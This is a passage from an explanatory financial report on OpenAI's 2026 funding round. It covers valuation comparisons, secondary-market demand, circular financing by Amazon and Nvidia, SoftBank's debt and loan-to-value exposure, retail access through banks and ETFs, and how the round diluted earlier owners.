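| Anthropic, $380 billion | $30 billion annualised, March 2026 | 13 |
| Anthropic, $380 billion | $22 billion, after Dresser's correction | 17 |
| Amazon, about $2.2 trillion | About $717 billion in 2025 | 3 |

Even with Dresser's correction, OpenAI was valued at about twice as much as Anthropic per dollar of revenue. But Anthropic's investors had agreed to its $380 billion valuation earlier in the year, before much of its growth. That valuation was 42 times its annualised revenue at the end of 2025, which was $9 billion. Anthropic looked cheap in March largely because its revenue had more than tripled in three months while its official valuation stayed the same.

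Amazon's market value is as of 27 February and comes from BingX's *Amazon Commits $50 Billion to OpenAI in Record $110 Billion Round* (2026). The two multiples are only loosely comparable because Amazon is profitable, grows far more slowly than OpenAI, and gets much of its revenue from selling goods at thin margins. An $852 billion company would have ranked about thirteenth in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

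### Arguments over the price

OpenAI justified the price mainly by its growth. Its revenue had risen from $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024 to $2 billion a month, a sixfold increase in about 15 months. OpenAI said its revenue was growing four times faster than that of "the companies who defined the Internet and mobile eras", including Alphabet and Meta. Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* (2026) also described this growth as OpenAI's case for the premium. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chairman, called the company "a clear leader" with an unparalleled user base.

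A rough calculation shows how much growth the price required. For an investor to earn 15% a year for five years, the $852 billion valuation would have to rise to about $1.7 trillion. If the stock market then valued OpenAI at ten times its revenue, the company would need sales of about $171 billion a year, seven times the rate of March 2026. Sales would have to grow by 48% a year for five years, and faster if later share sales diluted the investor. OpenAI had recently grown much faster than that, but fast growth gets harder to sustain as a company gets bigger. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI would by then earn enough profit to justify the multiple.

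Some of OpenAI's own investors doubted the price. One who had also backed Anthropic told the Financial Times that buying into the round made sense only if OpenAI could go public at $1.2 trillion or more, at least 41% above the March valuation. The investor found this harder to justify when Anthropic was available at a $380 billion valuation. In the autumn OpenAI sought funding at $1.25 trillion, slightly above the investor's threshold, but had still not completed that new round in early December.

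Other critics thought OpenAI's early lead was fading. Jai Das, president of the investment firm Sapphire Ventures, called the company "the Netscape of AI", after the web browser company that Microsoft overtook in the 1990s. Das had not invested in either OpenAI or Anthropic. Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO* that ChatGPT was losing consumers to Google's Gemini while Anthropic was cutting into OpenAI's sales to businesses.

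PitchBook (2026) went further and concluded that the price was "fully decoupled" from the quality of the business. Its analysts scored OpenAI 4.8 out of 10 for quality and divided the valuation by that score, which gave $177.5 billion a point, compared with $15.1 billion for the software company Databricks. The low score is a real criticism, but the division is a poor test of price because it ignores the size of the company. If two companies had the same score, and one earned ten times as much profit and was valued ten times as high, it would look ten times as overpriced.

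Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, responded to doubts about the valuation by pointing out that the round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors wanted more shares than OpenAI was selling. This is good evidence that OpenAI could have raised more at $687.69 a share, but weaker evidence that the whole company was worth $852 billion, because Amazon and Nvidia, which supplied $80 billion of the money, also stood to gain from having OpenAI as a customer.

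### What buyers offered for existing shares

Secondary sales are another test of the price, because the buyers are usually investors with no other business with OpenAI. In spring 2026, some of these investors did not want the shares, and the rest offered less than $687.69.

The day after the round closed, *OpenAI Is Falling Out of Favor With Secondary Buyers* (Parmar, 2026) reported that about half a dozen institutions, including hedge funds and venture capital firms, had recently tried to sell about $600 million of OpenAI shares through the broker Next Round Capital. The broker's founder, Ken Smythe, said he could not find a buyer among hundreds of institutional investors, although such shares would have sold within days a year earlier. The same investors had $2 billion ready to spend on Anthropic.

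Next Round was seeing bids that valued OpenAI at about $765 billion. That is higher than the $730 billion pre-money valuation, but it covers the larger number of shares after the round, so it comes to about $617 a share, 10% less than Amazon paid. Bids for Anthropic valued it at around $600 billion, more than 50% above the valuation in its last round. At those prices, OpenAI was valued at 32 times its annualised revenue and Anthropic at 20 times, a much smaller gap than at their official valuations.

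OpenAI's round was oversubscribed while its existing shares went unsold. One possible reason, according to Parmar, is that investors may buy into a new round to stay on good terms with a company's founders, then sell some of their holding on the secondary market. Shares sold there may also come with fewer rights. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid sales without their permission, so many buyers get a stake in a special-purpose vehicle, a separate entity that holds the shares or a claim on them. OpenAI warned people to be "extremely cautious" of firms offering its stock in this way. Some of the 10% discount could therefore reflect the risks and costs of such deals rather than a lower opinion of OpenAI.

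The evidence is also thin. The unsold $600 million was less than 0.1% of the company, and Smythe and the other brokers earn money from trading, so they benefit from publicity about strong demand. But several marketplaces reported the same preference for Anthropic.

Demand for OpenAI shares recovered in the summer, after the company released new models and Codex attracted more users. By July the shares were trading at a valuation of $933 billion on the platform Caplight, up 20% in three months, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI has seen a 'resurgence' of interest in secondary markets*. That implies a valuation of about $778 billion in April, close to the bids Next Round had reported. An investor who bought in the March round was up about 10% on paper by July, though Business Insider cautions that prices in such a fragmented market are estimates. Anthropic remained more popular, with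 five buyers for every two seeking OpenAI shares, according to one broker. Fortune (2026) reported in September that demand for Anthropic shares still far exceeded demand for OpenAI's.

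## Investors that are also suppliers

Amazon and Nvidia committed $80 billion of the $122 billion, and both also sell computing power or chips that OpenAI uses. Some of the money they invested will therefore come back to them as revenue. Microsoft, an earlier investor and OpenAI's main cloud supplier, was already in this position.

A strategic investor is one that also does business with the company it invests in. If the company spends much of the investment on that investor's goods, the arrangement is called circular financing.

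### How it differs from credit and from an ordinary stake

Suppliers often help customers buy by letting them pay later, an arrangement called vendor credit. Nvidia usually expects payment shortly after delivery but gives some customers with strong credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay, according to Nvidia (2026). A customer that buys $1 million of chips on those terms owes $1 million regardless of how its business does. Nvidia can lose the money if the customer fails, but it can't earn more than the agreed price.

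An ordinary shareholder has no such claim to repayment. The investment manager T. Rowe Price, for example, advises accounts that bought OpenAI shares, but it doesn't rent out data centres. Those accounts profit only if the shares rise or pay dividends.

In circular financing, a supplier buys shares in a customer that also orders its products. The supplier takes more risk than a lender because the customer never has to repay the investment, but the supplier can profit from both the sales and the shares.

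Whether these deals count as circular financing is a matter of degree. OpenAI can pool the money from all its investors with its own revenue, so nobody can identify which dollars return to Amazon. But an analyst can compare how much a supplier invested with how much OpenAI agreed to buy from it, and check whether the contracts link the investment to the purchases.

### Following one dollar

In the simplest case, Amazon invests a dollar in OpenAI, which spends it on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS had operating income of $17.77 billion on sales of $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). That is about 39 cents of operating profit per dollar of sales, so this example assumes that serving OpenAI costs AWS the other 61 cents.

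| Step | Amazon's accounts | OpenAI's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys $1 of new shares | Cash falls by $1 and investments rise by $1 | Cash and shareholders' equity rise by $1, with no revenue |
| OpenAI spends the $1 on AWS | Revenue rises by $1, costs by 61 cents and operating income by 39 cents | Cash falls by $1 and expenses rise by $1 |
| OpenAI later sells similar shares for 20% more | Investments rise by 20 cents, which Amazon records as non-operating income | No gain on the original dollar |

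After the second step, Amazon has its dollar back and still owns the shares. Providing the computing cost it 61 cents, so it has in effect bought $1 of shares for 61 cents. OpenAI has spent the dollar on computing that it used to train models or serve customers.

If the shares later became worthless, Amazon would write off $1, but its total loss would be 61 cents because it had already earned 39 cents on the sale. Amazon would report the sale as AWS revenue straight away, while the write-off would come later, possibly by years, and outside operating income, so an investor who looked only at AWS's growth would miss the loss.

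The money Nvidia invests in OpenAI returns to it indirectly. In December 2025 OpenAI was still getting Nvidia chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, according to *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed* (Roytburg, 2025). The cloud company buys the chips and rents them to OpenAI. Nvidia records revenue from the cloud company, often before OpenAI has paid any rent on those chips. Part of the rent also covers electricity, buildings and the cloud company's profit, so only part of each dollar returns to Nvidia. Nvidia earned a gross margin of about 75% on that part in mid-2026.

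Nvidia's accounts don't show how much of its revenue came from OpenAI's spending. Nvidia estimates only that "one AI research and deployment company", a phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, contributed a meaningful amount by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers.

### Amazon's investment and the cloud contract

When Amazon announced its $50 billion investment, it said that it and OpenAI had expanded their existing $38 billion AWS cloud contract by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI also committed to use about two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. The commitment covers Trainium3 and its successor, Trainium4, which Amazon expected to start delivering in 2027.

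If OpenAI spreads the extra $100 billion evenly, it will pay Amazon $12.5 billion a year and match Amazon's investment after four years. Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July 2026, well before most of OpenAI's cloud bills fall due.

The contract is a significant but not dominant part of AWS's business. AWS's annualised sales had reached $184 billion by the third quarter of 2026 (Amazon, 2026), and $12.5 billion is about 7% of that. OpenAI probably accounts for a larger share of AWS's backlog, the orders customers have signed for but not yet received. 鲍 (2026) reported in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* that the backlog stood at $578 billion. If all $138 billion of OpenAI's two agreements were still outstanding, they would make up almost a quarter of it.

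Amazon also gained products to sell. AWS became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents, though OpenAI can still sell it itself. The two companies also agreed to develop a service that lets programs remember earlier work. It will run on Bedrock, where AWS customers can use AI models from several developers. OpenAI will also adapt models for Amazon's own consumer products.

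The Trainium commitment may be worth more to Amazon than the sales it brings. When OpenAI uses Trainium instead of an Nvidia chip, Amazon doesn't have to pay Nvidia's margin. Having a customer as prominent as OpenAI also helps Amazon persuade others to switch, and Amazon plans to offer the chip outside its own cloud by the end of 2027. When Amazon announced the deal, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, welcomed both OpenAI's decision "to go big" on Trainium and the chance to invest.

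Under the contracts, ending the collaboration agreement between Amazon and OpenAI would also have ended Amazon's obligation to invest the last $35 billion, so Amazon was not a purely financial investor.

### How Nvidia's $100 billion became $30 billion

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which OpenAI would deploy at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as the capacity came online. Roytburg reported analysts' estimates that the deal could bring Nvidia as much as $500 billion in revenue. On those figures, Nvidia would have invested up to 20 cents in OpenAI shares for every dollar of sales.

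Nvidia's shares rose 4% on the news, but the companies had not signed a binding contract. More than two months later, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told an investor conference, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement." She said Nvidia had left the deal out of its sales outlook for 2025 and 2026. Nvidia had also warned in a regulatory filing that it might never complete the investment.

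On 1 February 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei that Nvidia's proposed $100 billion investment in OpenAI was "never a commitment". He said OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to that amount and that Nvidia would consider each funding round separately, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). Huang was legally right, because the parties had signed only a letter of intent. But he had earlier called the plan "the biggest AI infrastructure project in history", so investors had some reason to expect more.

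Later that month the Financial Times reported that the companies had replaced the multi-year plan with a simpler $30 billion purchase of shares in OpenAI's next funding round, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026). Under the reported deal, OpenAI no longer had to bring data centres online to receive each part of the money.

OpenAI could spend Nvidia's money on salaries or even on Amazon's competing Trainium chips, which made the arrangement less circular. But OpenAI still planned to use five gigawatts of Nvidia capacity, and in August Nvidia guaranteed part of OpenAI's lease payments at an Ohio site that will use Nvidia's chips almost exclusively.

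### Do these deals inflate demand?

Critics of circular financing argue that suppliers' money lets AI companies order more computing than they could otherwise afford. The suppliers' sales then exceed what customers would buy with their own money, and the suppliers may build too much.

Nvidia accepts part of this argument. It wrote in its August report that AI developers have significant demand but "currently lack the ability to secure long-term infrastructure contracts", and that it helps them obtain sites and financing. But it believes the demand is real and only the financing is missing.

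The companies point to how quickly customers use what they build. Nvidia said its computing was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve" (*Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). It expected limited supply to hold its growth to about 70% the next year, although customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling. In October Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026).

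This is good evidence that the chips would still be used if OpenAI bought fewer. It is weaker evidence that customers can pay for them in the long run, since OpenAI uses much of its computing to serve people who pay nothing. Some other buyers also depend on suppliers' money. Amazon had invested $8 billion in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and Nvidia had planned to invest $10 billion.

Nvidia's revenue in the nine months to 25 October 2026 was about $294 billion. Its $30 billion investment in OpenAI could have directly funded at most about a tenth of that, even if all the money had returned to Nvidia as sales in that time. The indirect effect on sales could be larger, because Nvidia's investment may encourage banks and other investors to give OpenAI more money.

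### Linked risks

A second objection is that these investments let trouble at one company spread to the others. Nvidia had $99 billion of equity investments at the end of July and had promised another $25 billion, subject to conditions. Many of the companies it invests in buy its chips or finance others that do.

Nvidia has taken on similar risks without buying shares. It has agreed to rent up to $36 billion of computing from certain cloud companies that buy its chips, and the commitment shrinks as they find other customers. If one of these companies can't rent out the chips it bought, Nvidia has to pay for the unused computing, even though it has already recorded the chip sale. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia's chip sales would drop while these payments rose.

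According to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, this strategy secures customers and power for Nvidia but increases its exposure to partners that might not pay. Nvidia says its commitments are selective, and in August it signed preliminary agreements with large financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. That would move much of the risk from Nvidia to others, although two of the firms, BlackRock and Blackstone, had also taken part in OpenAI's round.

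### What if OpenAI faltered?

The biggest worry is that Amazon and Nvidia would lose sales and see their investments fall in value at the same time. In a rough hypothetical case, OpenAI's shares would lose half their value and the company would halve its average spending under the $100 billion expansion.

Amazon would lose $25 billion on its stake and $6.25 billion a year in revenue. At AWS's average margin, the lost sales would reduce annual operating income by about $2.4 billion. The damage would be greater at first, because Amazon would still have to pay for the empty data centres until it found new customers. Even so, the company had operating income of $28.1 billion in the third quarter alone. Nvidia would lose $15 billion on its stake, less than a quarter of the $65.3 billion it reported earning in the three months to 25 October. It would also lose some chip sales, but its accounts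 don't include the figures needed to estimate them.

Both companies could therefore survive a decline at OpenAI. Huang argued in August that they also depended on it less than before. A year earlier, he said, "one lab alone was driving the buildout", but by August several leading labs were growing in parallel (Nvidia, 2026). Jassy similarly expects six to eight comparable leading models within two or three years.

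This reply works well if OpenAI loses customers to a rival. Amazon's large stake in Anthropic would probably gain value, and Anthropic would need more computing. The reply is much weaker if OpenAI falters because people won't pay enough for AI in general. Both stakes would then lose value, and Amazon would be left with too many data centres.

Amazon is spending heavily on the assumption that this won't happen. It planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, and over the year to 30 September it spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in. Its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it reported this, partly because investors worried about the spending. Financial analysts had been more optimistic in the summer. Their forecasts implied that AWS's growth and profits would more than make up for the cost, according to *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026).

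### The gains that Amazon and Nvidia recorded

Both companies reported large profits on AI investments in 2026, but most of them did not come from OpenAI.

Nvidia records most stakes in private companies at the price it paid and changes the value when a similar share in the same company sells at a different price, or when the stake has clearly lost value. If Nvidia bought shares for $10 million and the company later sold similar ones for 50% more, Nvidia would record a $5 million gain without receiving any cash. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) describes how Amazon made the same kind of adjustment to the value of its preferred stock in Anthropic.

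| Company and period | Gains before tax | How much came from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, January to March | $16.8 billion | None, since all of it came from Anthropic |
| Amazon, April to June | $53.4 billion, including other non-operating income | Not disclosed, but Amazon attributes the total primarily to Anthropic |
| Nvidia, 26 January to 26 April | $15.9 billion | Not disclosed, at most about $2.6 billion |
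| Nvidia, 27 April to 26 July | $7.8 billion | Not disclosed, at most about $4.9 billion |

The first- and second-quarter Amazon figures come from Amazon (2026). In the second quarter, Amazon's income from these stakes was almost twice its operating income, so Sapariya and colleagues preferred operating income as a measure of its performance. Amazon's net income fell slightly in the third quarter, mainly because it had recorded a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic a year earlier.

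Nvidia's gains on OpenAI in each quarter were at most its total unrealised gains on all private companies, and probably far lower. Nvidia bought its new shares in a round priced in February, and OpenAI had not completed another by July. In the following quarter, Nvidia earned $2.70 per share with investment gains and a few other items, and $2.68 without them, so any net gain was small.

Amazon and Nvidia may still make larger gains on OpenAI. If OpenAI completed its new round at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, with the same number of shares as after the March round, its share price would be 47% higher than in March. Amazon's stake would gain about $23 billion on paper and Nvidia's about $14 billion.

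### Questions from competition regulators

Investments by suppliers can also raise competition problems. A chipmaker might send scarce chips to a company it part-owns before supplying that company's rivals, or an AI developer might favour its investor's chips over better ones.

Nvidia disclosed in August that antitrust authorities in the US, China, South Korea, Britain and the EU had sent it wide-ranging requests for information, and that it expected more. The authorities asked how it allocates supplies and about its investments in, and agreements with, companies that develop AI models. A request for information is not an accusation, and Nvidia did not name those companies.

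Amazon's purchase of its last $35 billion of shares also depended on regulatory approvals. It completed the purchase in July, so it had either obtained them or waived the condition.

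## Borrowed money and individual investors

Amazon and Nvidia could each cover the loss from a large fall in OpenAI's value with a few months' profit. SoftBank was more exposed because it had borrowed to invest. If OpenAI's valuation halved from $852 billion, SoftBank's stake of about 13% would lose roughly $55 billion. The individuals who put over $3 billion into the round through banks would lose about $1.5 billion.

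SoftBank also has an unrealized gain that those individuals lack. It paid $64.6 billion in total, much of it at earlier and lower prices, for a stake worth about $110 billion at the March price. OpenAI's shares could therefore fall about 41% before SoftBank had a loss, while people who bought in March would lose money on any fall. SoftBank would still owe its lenders the full amount it borrowed, however far the shares fell.

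### SoftBank's bridge loan

A bridge loan is a short-term loan that covers a payment until the borrower can raise longer-term money. A family might take one to buy a new house before selling the old one. If the old house sells late or for less than expected, the family still has to repay the loan on time.

SoftBank arranged its bridge facility on 27 March 2026, four days before OpenAI's round closed. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG agreed to lend up to $40 billion until 25 March 2027, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). The facility was unsecured, meaning SoftBank pledged no assets the banks could seize if it failed to repay. It was SoftBank's largest dollar loan ever, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank secures $40B bridge loan to fund its OpenAI bet* (2026).

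SoftBank drew $30 billion in April and July, including $10 billion on 1 July for the second tranche. The first two tranches cost $20 billion, so it borrowed $10 billion more than it paid OpenAI in that time. The agreement allowed this because it also covered general corporate purposes.

On 9 September SoftBank announced that it would repay the remaining $25.9 billion six days later, more than six months early, in SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026). It raised most of the money for this from a new bank loan and from its shares in two chip companies, Intel and Arm. Bonds then paid for the third tranche. The main amounts come from 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026) and News On Japan's *SoftBank Expands AI Investments With 1.76 Trillion Yen Bond Issue*:

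| Source of the money | Amount | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year loan from about 20 banks | $11.87 billion | Repaying the bridge loan |
| Forward sale of all its Intel shares | $7.35 billion | Repaying the bridge loan |
| Larger loan backed by Arm shares | $5.0 billion | Repaying the bridge loan |
| Bonds for overseas institutions | $10 billion and €1 billion | Third tranche |

In the forward sale, SoftBank received cash immediately and agreed to settle the contract later with Intel shares or their value. Intel's shares then rose, which cost SoftBank ¥322 billion (about $2 billion) on the contract.

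The two-year loan attracted more money than SoftBank had first sought, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). So banks were still willing to lend, and SoftBank no longer had to find $25.9 billion by March. On 30 September, it cancelled the last, unused $10 billion of the bridge facility.

But SoftBank had mostly replaced one debt with others. The group's finance costs more than doubled to ¥791 billion (about $5 billion) in the six months to September, partly because of interest on the bridge loan and the cost of ending it early.

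### The gains were on paper

SoftBank records its OpenAI shares at fair value, an estimate of what they would sell for. It updates the estimate every quarter and reports any change as a gain or loss, even if it sells nothing.

SoftBank's second Vision Fund, which holds the OpenAI shares, recorded gains of $42.1 billion on them in the year to March 2026, out of roughly $46 billion for the whole Vision Fund business, according to Quartz (2026). From January to March 2026, SoftBank earned ¥1.83 trillion ($11.6 billion). Bloomberg's *SoftBank Profit Jumps After Emboldened Son Bets More on OpenAI* (2026) described this as a sign of SoftBank's growing reliance on OpenAI.

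SoftBank's total gain on OpenAI was $45.0 billion at the end of September, the same as in March. It had paid $54.6 billion for shares it valued at $99.6 billion. Without a further gain on OpenAI to offset its other losses, SoftBank lost ¥768 billion in those six months, including a ¥597 billion charge for power equipment for American data centres.

SoftBank can turn the gain into cash only by selling shares or borrowing against them. In August it used its OpenAI stake to borrow $10 billion, about a tenth of the stake's recorded value.

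### How far could OpenAI fall before SoftBank reached its limits?

SoftBank limits its borrowing with a ratio called loan-to-value, or LTV:

LTV = net debt ÷ value of holdings

Net debt is what SoftBank owes minus its cash. SoftBank aims to keep the ratio below 25% in normal times and sets a ceiling of 35% in emergencies. At the end of September 2026 it reported an LTV of 15.9% and a net asset value, meaning holdings minus net debt, of ¥59.8 trillion. Those two figures are enough to work out the others:

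value of holdings = ¥59.8 trillion ÷ (1 − 0.159) = ¥71.1 trillion

net debt = ¥71.1 trillion − ¥59.8 trillion = ¥11.3 trillion

SoftBank's stake in OpenAI was worth about ¥15.7 trillion at ¥158 to the dollar. If the stake lost half its value, SoftBank's holdings would fall to ¥63.2 trillion. Its debt would stay the same, so its loan-to-value ratio would rise to 17.9%.

On 1 October SoftBank paid OpenAI the last $10 billion, which added about ¥1.6 trillion to both its net debt and its holdings. The second column of percentages includes that payment but keeps everything else the same:

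| Fall in OpenAI's value | LTV on 30 September | LTV after the third tranche |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 17.7% |
| 25% | 16.8% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 17.9% | 20.1% |
| 75% | 19.1% | 21.6% |

Even a 75% fall in OpenAI's value would leave SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio (LTV) below its normal limit if nothing else changed. But SoftBank's other holdings would probably fall too, because they include Arm and many other companies whose value depends on AI. If OpenAI lost half its value and everything else lost a quarter, the LTV would reach about 26%. SoftBank's net asset value had already fallen 17% between June and September, with no change in the value it recorded for OpenAI.

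SoftBank's official loan-to-value ratio (LTV) also understates its leverage. SoftBank Group explains in its annual report that it subtracts borrowing backed by particular assets from both its debt and the value of its holdings. If that applies to the $22.35 billion it raised using its OpenAI, Intel and Arm shares, adding the money back to both would lift September's LTV from 15.9% to about 20%. Part of the improvement from repaying the bridge loan therefore came from replacing it with debt that the ratio excludes.

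### Who would absorb SoftBank's losses?

SoftBank's shareholders would lose first, and by November their shares had fallen by more than half from a peak in June. Business Standard's *SoftBank Group's market value halves from its peak as AI fears grow* (2026) attributed the fall to rising borrowing costs, the risks of funding investments with debt, and competition in AI. In September, the shares fell as much as 13% in one day, just after Altman said that OpenAI would not list in 2026.

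SoftBank's lenders would lose money only if it could not repay them. S&P, a credit-rating agency, rated the notes SoftBank Group sold in April BB+, the highest grade below investment grade. Investors call such debt junk, although a BB+ borrower is much safer than the name suggests. S&P gives the grade to borrowers that can meet their debts for now but would be vulnerable if conditions worsened. SoftBank pays 7.375% a year on the longest euro notes in that sale, which run for eight years. The Next Web reported in March that the pace and scale of the OpenAI investment worried rating agencies.

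Unsecured lenders have an extra reason to worry about the autumn refinancing. If SoftBank failed, lenders with a claim on its Arm or OpenAI shares could recover their money from those shares first, leaving unsecured lenders to divide what remained.

Some of those unsecured lenders are ordinary Japanese savers. In September SoftBank sold individuals ¥1 trillion (about $6.5 billion) of seven-year bonds, Japan's largest corporate bond ever. That is more than twice what individuals invested in OpenAI's round through banks. Each bond costs ¥1 million and pays 4.75% a year before tax, according to SoftBank Group's *Determination of Terms and Conditions for the Issuance* (2026). The rate does not rise if OpenAI does well, but SoftBank's ability to repay depends on the value of assets such as OpenAI and Arm, as Seo (2026) pointed out in *SoftBank Group Corp. Issues Japan's Largest-Ever Corporate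 Bond*.

SoftBank's managers became more cautious in the autumn. In November its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, said it was not the time to invest aggressively, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). Analysts at the bank Macquarie thought SoftBank's wide exposure to AI had made it more sensitive to falling markets but still considered its balance sheet resilient. The LTV figures support their view of the balance sheet as long as SoftBank can keep refinancing its loans as they fall due.

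### Buying OpenAI shares through a bank

In the March round, OpenAI raised money from individuals through banks for the first time. In a typical sale of this kind, a bank offers the investment to its wealthier clients and pools their money in a separate fund. The fund buys the shares, so the company deals with one shareholder instead of thousands.

In the United States, private companies usually sell shares without registering them with the SEC, and the buyers in most such sales must be "accredited" investors. An individual generally qualifies with an income above $200,000 a year, or $300,000 together with a spouse, or with more than $1 million in wealth, excluding their main home. Banks often set higher minimums. So the buyers, whom The Next Web called retail investors, were probably much richer than most people who call themselves that.

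OpenAI announced the total without the banks' fees, which can significantly reduce a client's return. If a fund charges 2% at the start and 1% a year for five years, and sets aside all of those fees before buying shares, it would invest $93,000 of a client's $100,000. The shares would then have to rise by about 7.5% for the client to break even. Some funds also keep part of any profit.

Selling early is difficult. Under SEC rules, buyers of unregistered shares in a private company must usually hold them for at least a year before reselling them freely, and OpenAI forbids transfers without its permission. Clients who own part of a fund may also need the fund manager's consent. After a listing, they might have to wait several more months for a lock-up period to end. When these clients bought, many people expected OpenAI to list as early as the last quarter of 2026, but by December the clients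 were waiting for a listing in 2027.

### Private shares in ARK's funds

People who don't qualify for a private sale could get a small stake in OpenAI through ARK Invest, an American firm that manages technology funds. ARK was to put OpenAI shares into several of its exchange-traded funds, or ETFs. An ETF owns a collection of investments and has its own shares, which trade on a stock exchange. Anybody with a brokerage account can buy those shares, because the fund is the investor in OpenAI and the buyer owns only part of the fund.

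American rules allow an ETF to put up to 15% of its net assets into investments that it couldn't sell within a week without moving the price much. Private shares normally fall into this category. A fund can exceed the limit when investors withdraw money. For example, a $1 billion fund with $100 million of private shares has 10% of its assets in them. If investors withdraw $500 million and the fund sells listed shares to pay them, the proportion rises to 20%, and the fund has to get back under the limit.

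Pricing is harder still. An ETF values its assets every trading day. It can use the stock exchange's closing price for Apple or Nvidia, but its managers have to estimate a fair value for OpenAI from funding rounds, secondary sales and the company's results.

Secondary bids valued OpenAI at about $765 billion around the start of April 2026, and trades in July implied $933 billion. A fund manager who kept using the round's $852 billion valuation would have valued the company about a tenth above the April bids and about a tenth below the July trades.

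Errors in valuing private shares can move money from some ETF investors to others. Large trading firms can exchange blocks of ETF shares for the fund's assets, which normally keeps the ETF's price close to the value of what it owns. Suppose 3% of a fund is in OpenAI and those shares have lost 40% of their value, but the fund has not yet lowered its valuation. A trading firm hands in ETF shares officially worth $100 million. The fund can't easily hand over private shares, so it pays $3 million in cash for the OpenAI portion, which is really worth $1.8 million. The remaining investors bear the $1.2 million difference.

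Because the holding is so small, the risk to any one investor is modest. A 10% error in OpenAI's price would change the fund's value by only 0.3%.

### The arguments over wider access

Supporters of wider access argue that fast-growing companies now stay private for so long that most people miss much of the growth. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion to $852 billion in the eighteen months before the round closed, and although part of the increase was new money, early investors and employees still made very large gains. People without wealth or connections could invest only indirectly, such as through shares in Microsoft or SoftBank. It is also somewhat odd that the law lets anyone buy volatile listed shares but treats wealth as proof that a person understands private ones.

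OpenAI benefited as well. The Next Web noted that the sale gave it more shareholders with a financial interest in a successful listing.

Critics can answer that individuals got access only after most of that growth had happened. At about the time individuals were buying, some institutions were struggling to sell the OpenAI shares they already had. Other institutions invested in the same round, but they could study OpenAI more closely than individuals could and negotiate their own terms. Wealthy clients had become less keen to invest by the autumn, when OpenAI sought money at a higher valuation.

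The lack of public information is a more serious objection. A company that lists in the US must publish audited accounts and describe its main risks in an S-1, and it can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. OpenAI had not published an S-1 when it took the individuals' money. Fraud laws still protected them, but they had to judge an $852 billion company largely from what OpenAI and the banks chose to show them.

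ARK's investors know no more about OpenAI than the banks' clients do, but they can sell their ETF shares on any trading day. Their money is also spread across many companies, so they would lose far less if OpenAI failed. The ETF is therefore a much safer way to own a little of OpenAI for someone who can't afford to lose the whole investment.

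## Who owns and controls OpenAI after the round

Only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint OpenAI's directors, although the round reduced its stake from 26% to about 22%. SoftBank, Amazon and the banks' clients also own part of the company.

An owner's percentage determines how much of the company's value it gets. Control is the power to choose the directors, who hire the chief executive and approve major decisions. In a company with one vote per share, a larger stake usually brings more control. If OpenAI worked that way, Microsoft and SoftBank would together have about 36% of the votes and could outvote the Foundation. OpenAI avoids this by giving the Foundation a special class of stock.

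### How far the round diluted earlier owners

The new shares make up 14.3% of the company, so an owner who bought none keeps 85.7% of its earlier percentage:

new percentage = old percentage × ($730 billion ÷ $852 billion)

For the Foundation, 26% × 0.857 gives 22.3%. The table applies the formula to the holdings OpenAI published in October 2025, assuming they had not changed by March and that investors pay in full.

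| Owner | October 2025 | After the round | Value at the March price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | 23.1% | $197 billion |
| Employees, former employees and earlier investors | 47% | 40.3% | $343 billion |
| Buyers of the new shares | None | 14.3% | $122 billion |

Some owners appear in two rows. SoftBank, for example, already had about 11% and bought more.

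Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI at the end of December 2025, according to Game Industry Library (2026), and about 25% on 30 June 2026, according to Microsoft's accounts. The June figure is higher than the 23.1% in the table, probably because OpenAI issues shares only when investors pay. OpenAI would have had to issue about $58 billion of new shares to reduce Microsoft's stake from 27% to 25%. It had received at least $38.7 billion by then, plus whatever Nvidia and the smaller investors had paid, so the figures are consistent. Microsoft's stake would then have kept falling as Amazon and SoftBank paid the rest.

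Microsoft's annual report also shows that the $13 billion often described as its investment is the amount it has committed, of which it had paid $11.9 billion by the end of June. The total commitment hadn't changed since December, so Microsoft either put very little into the March round or counts that purchase separately.

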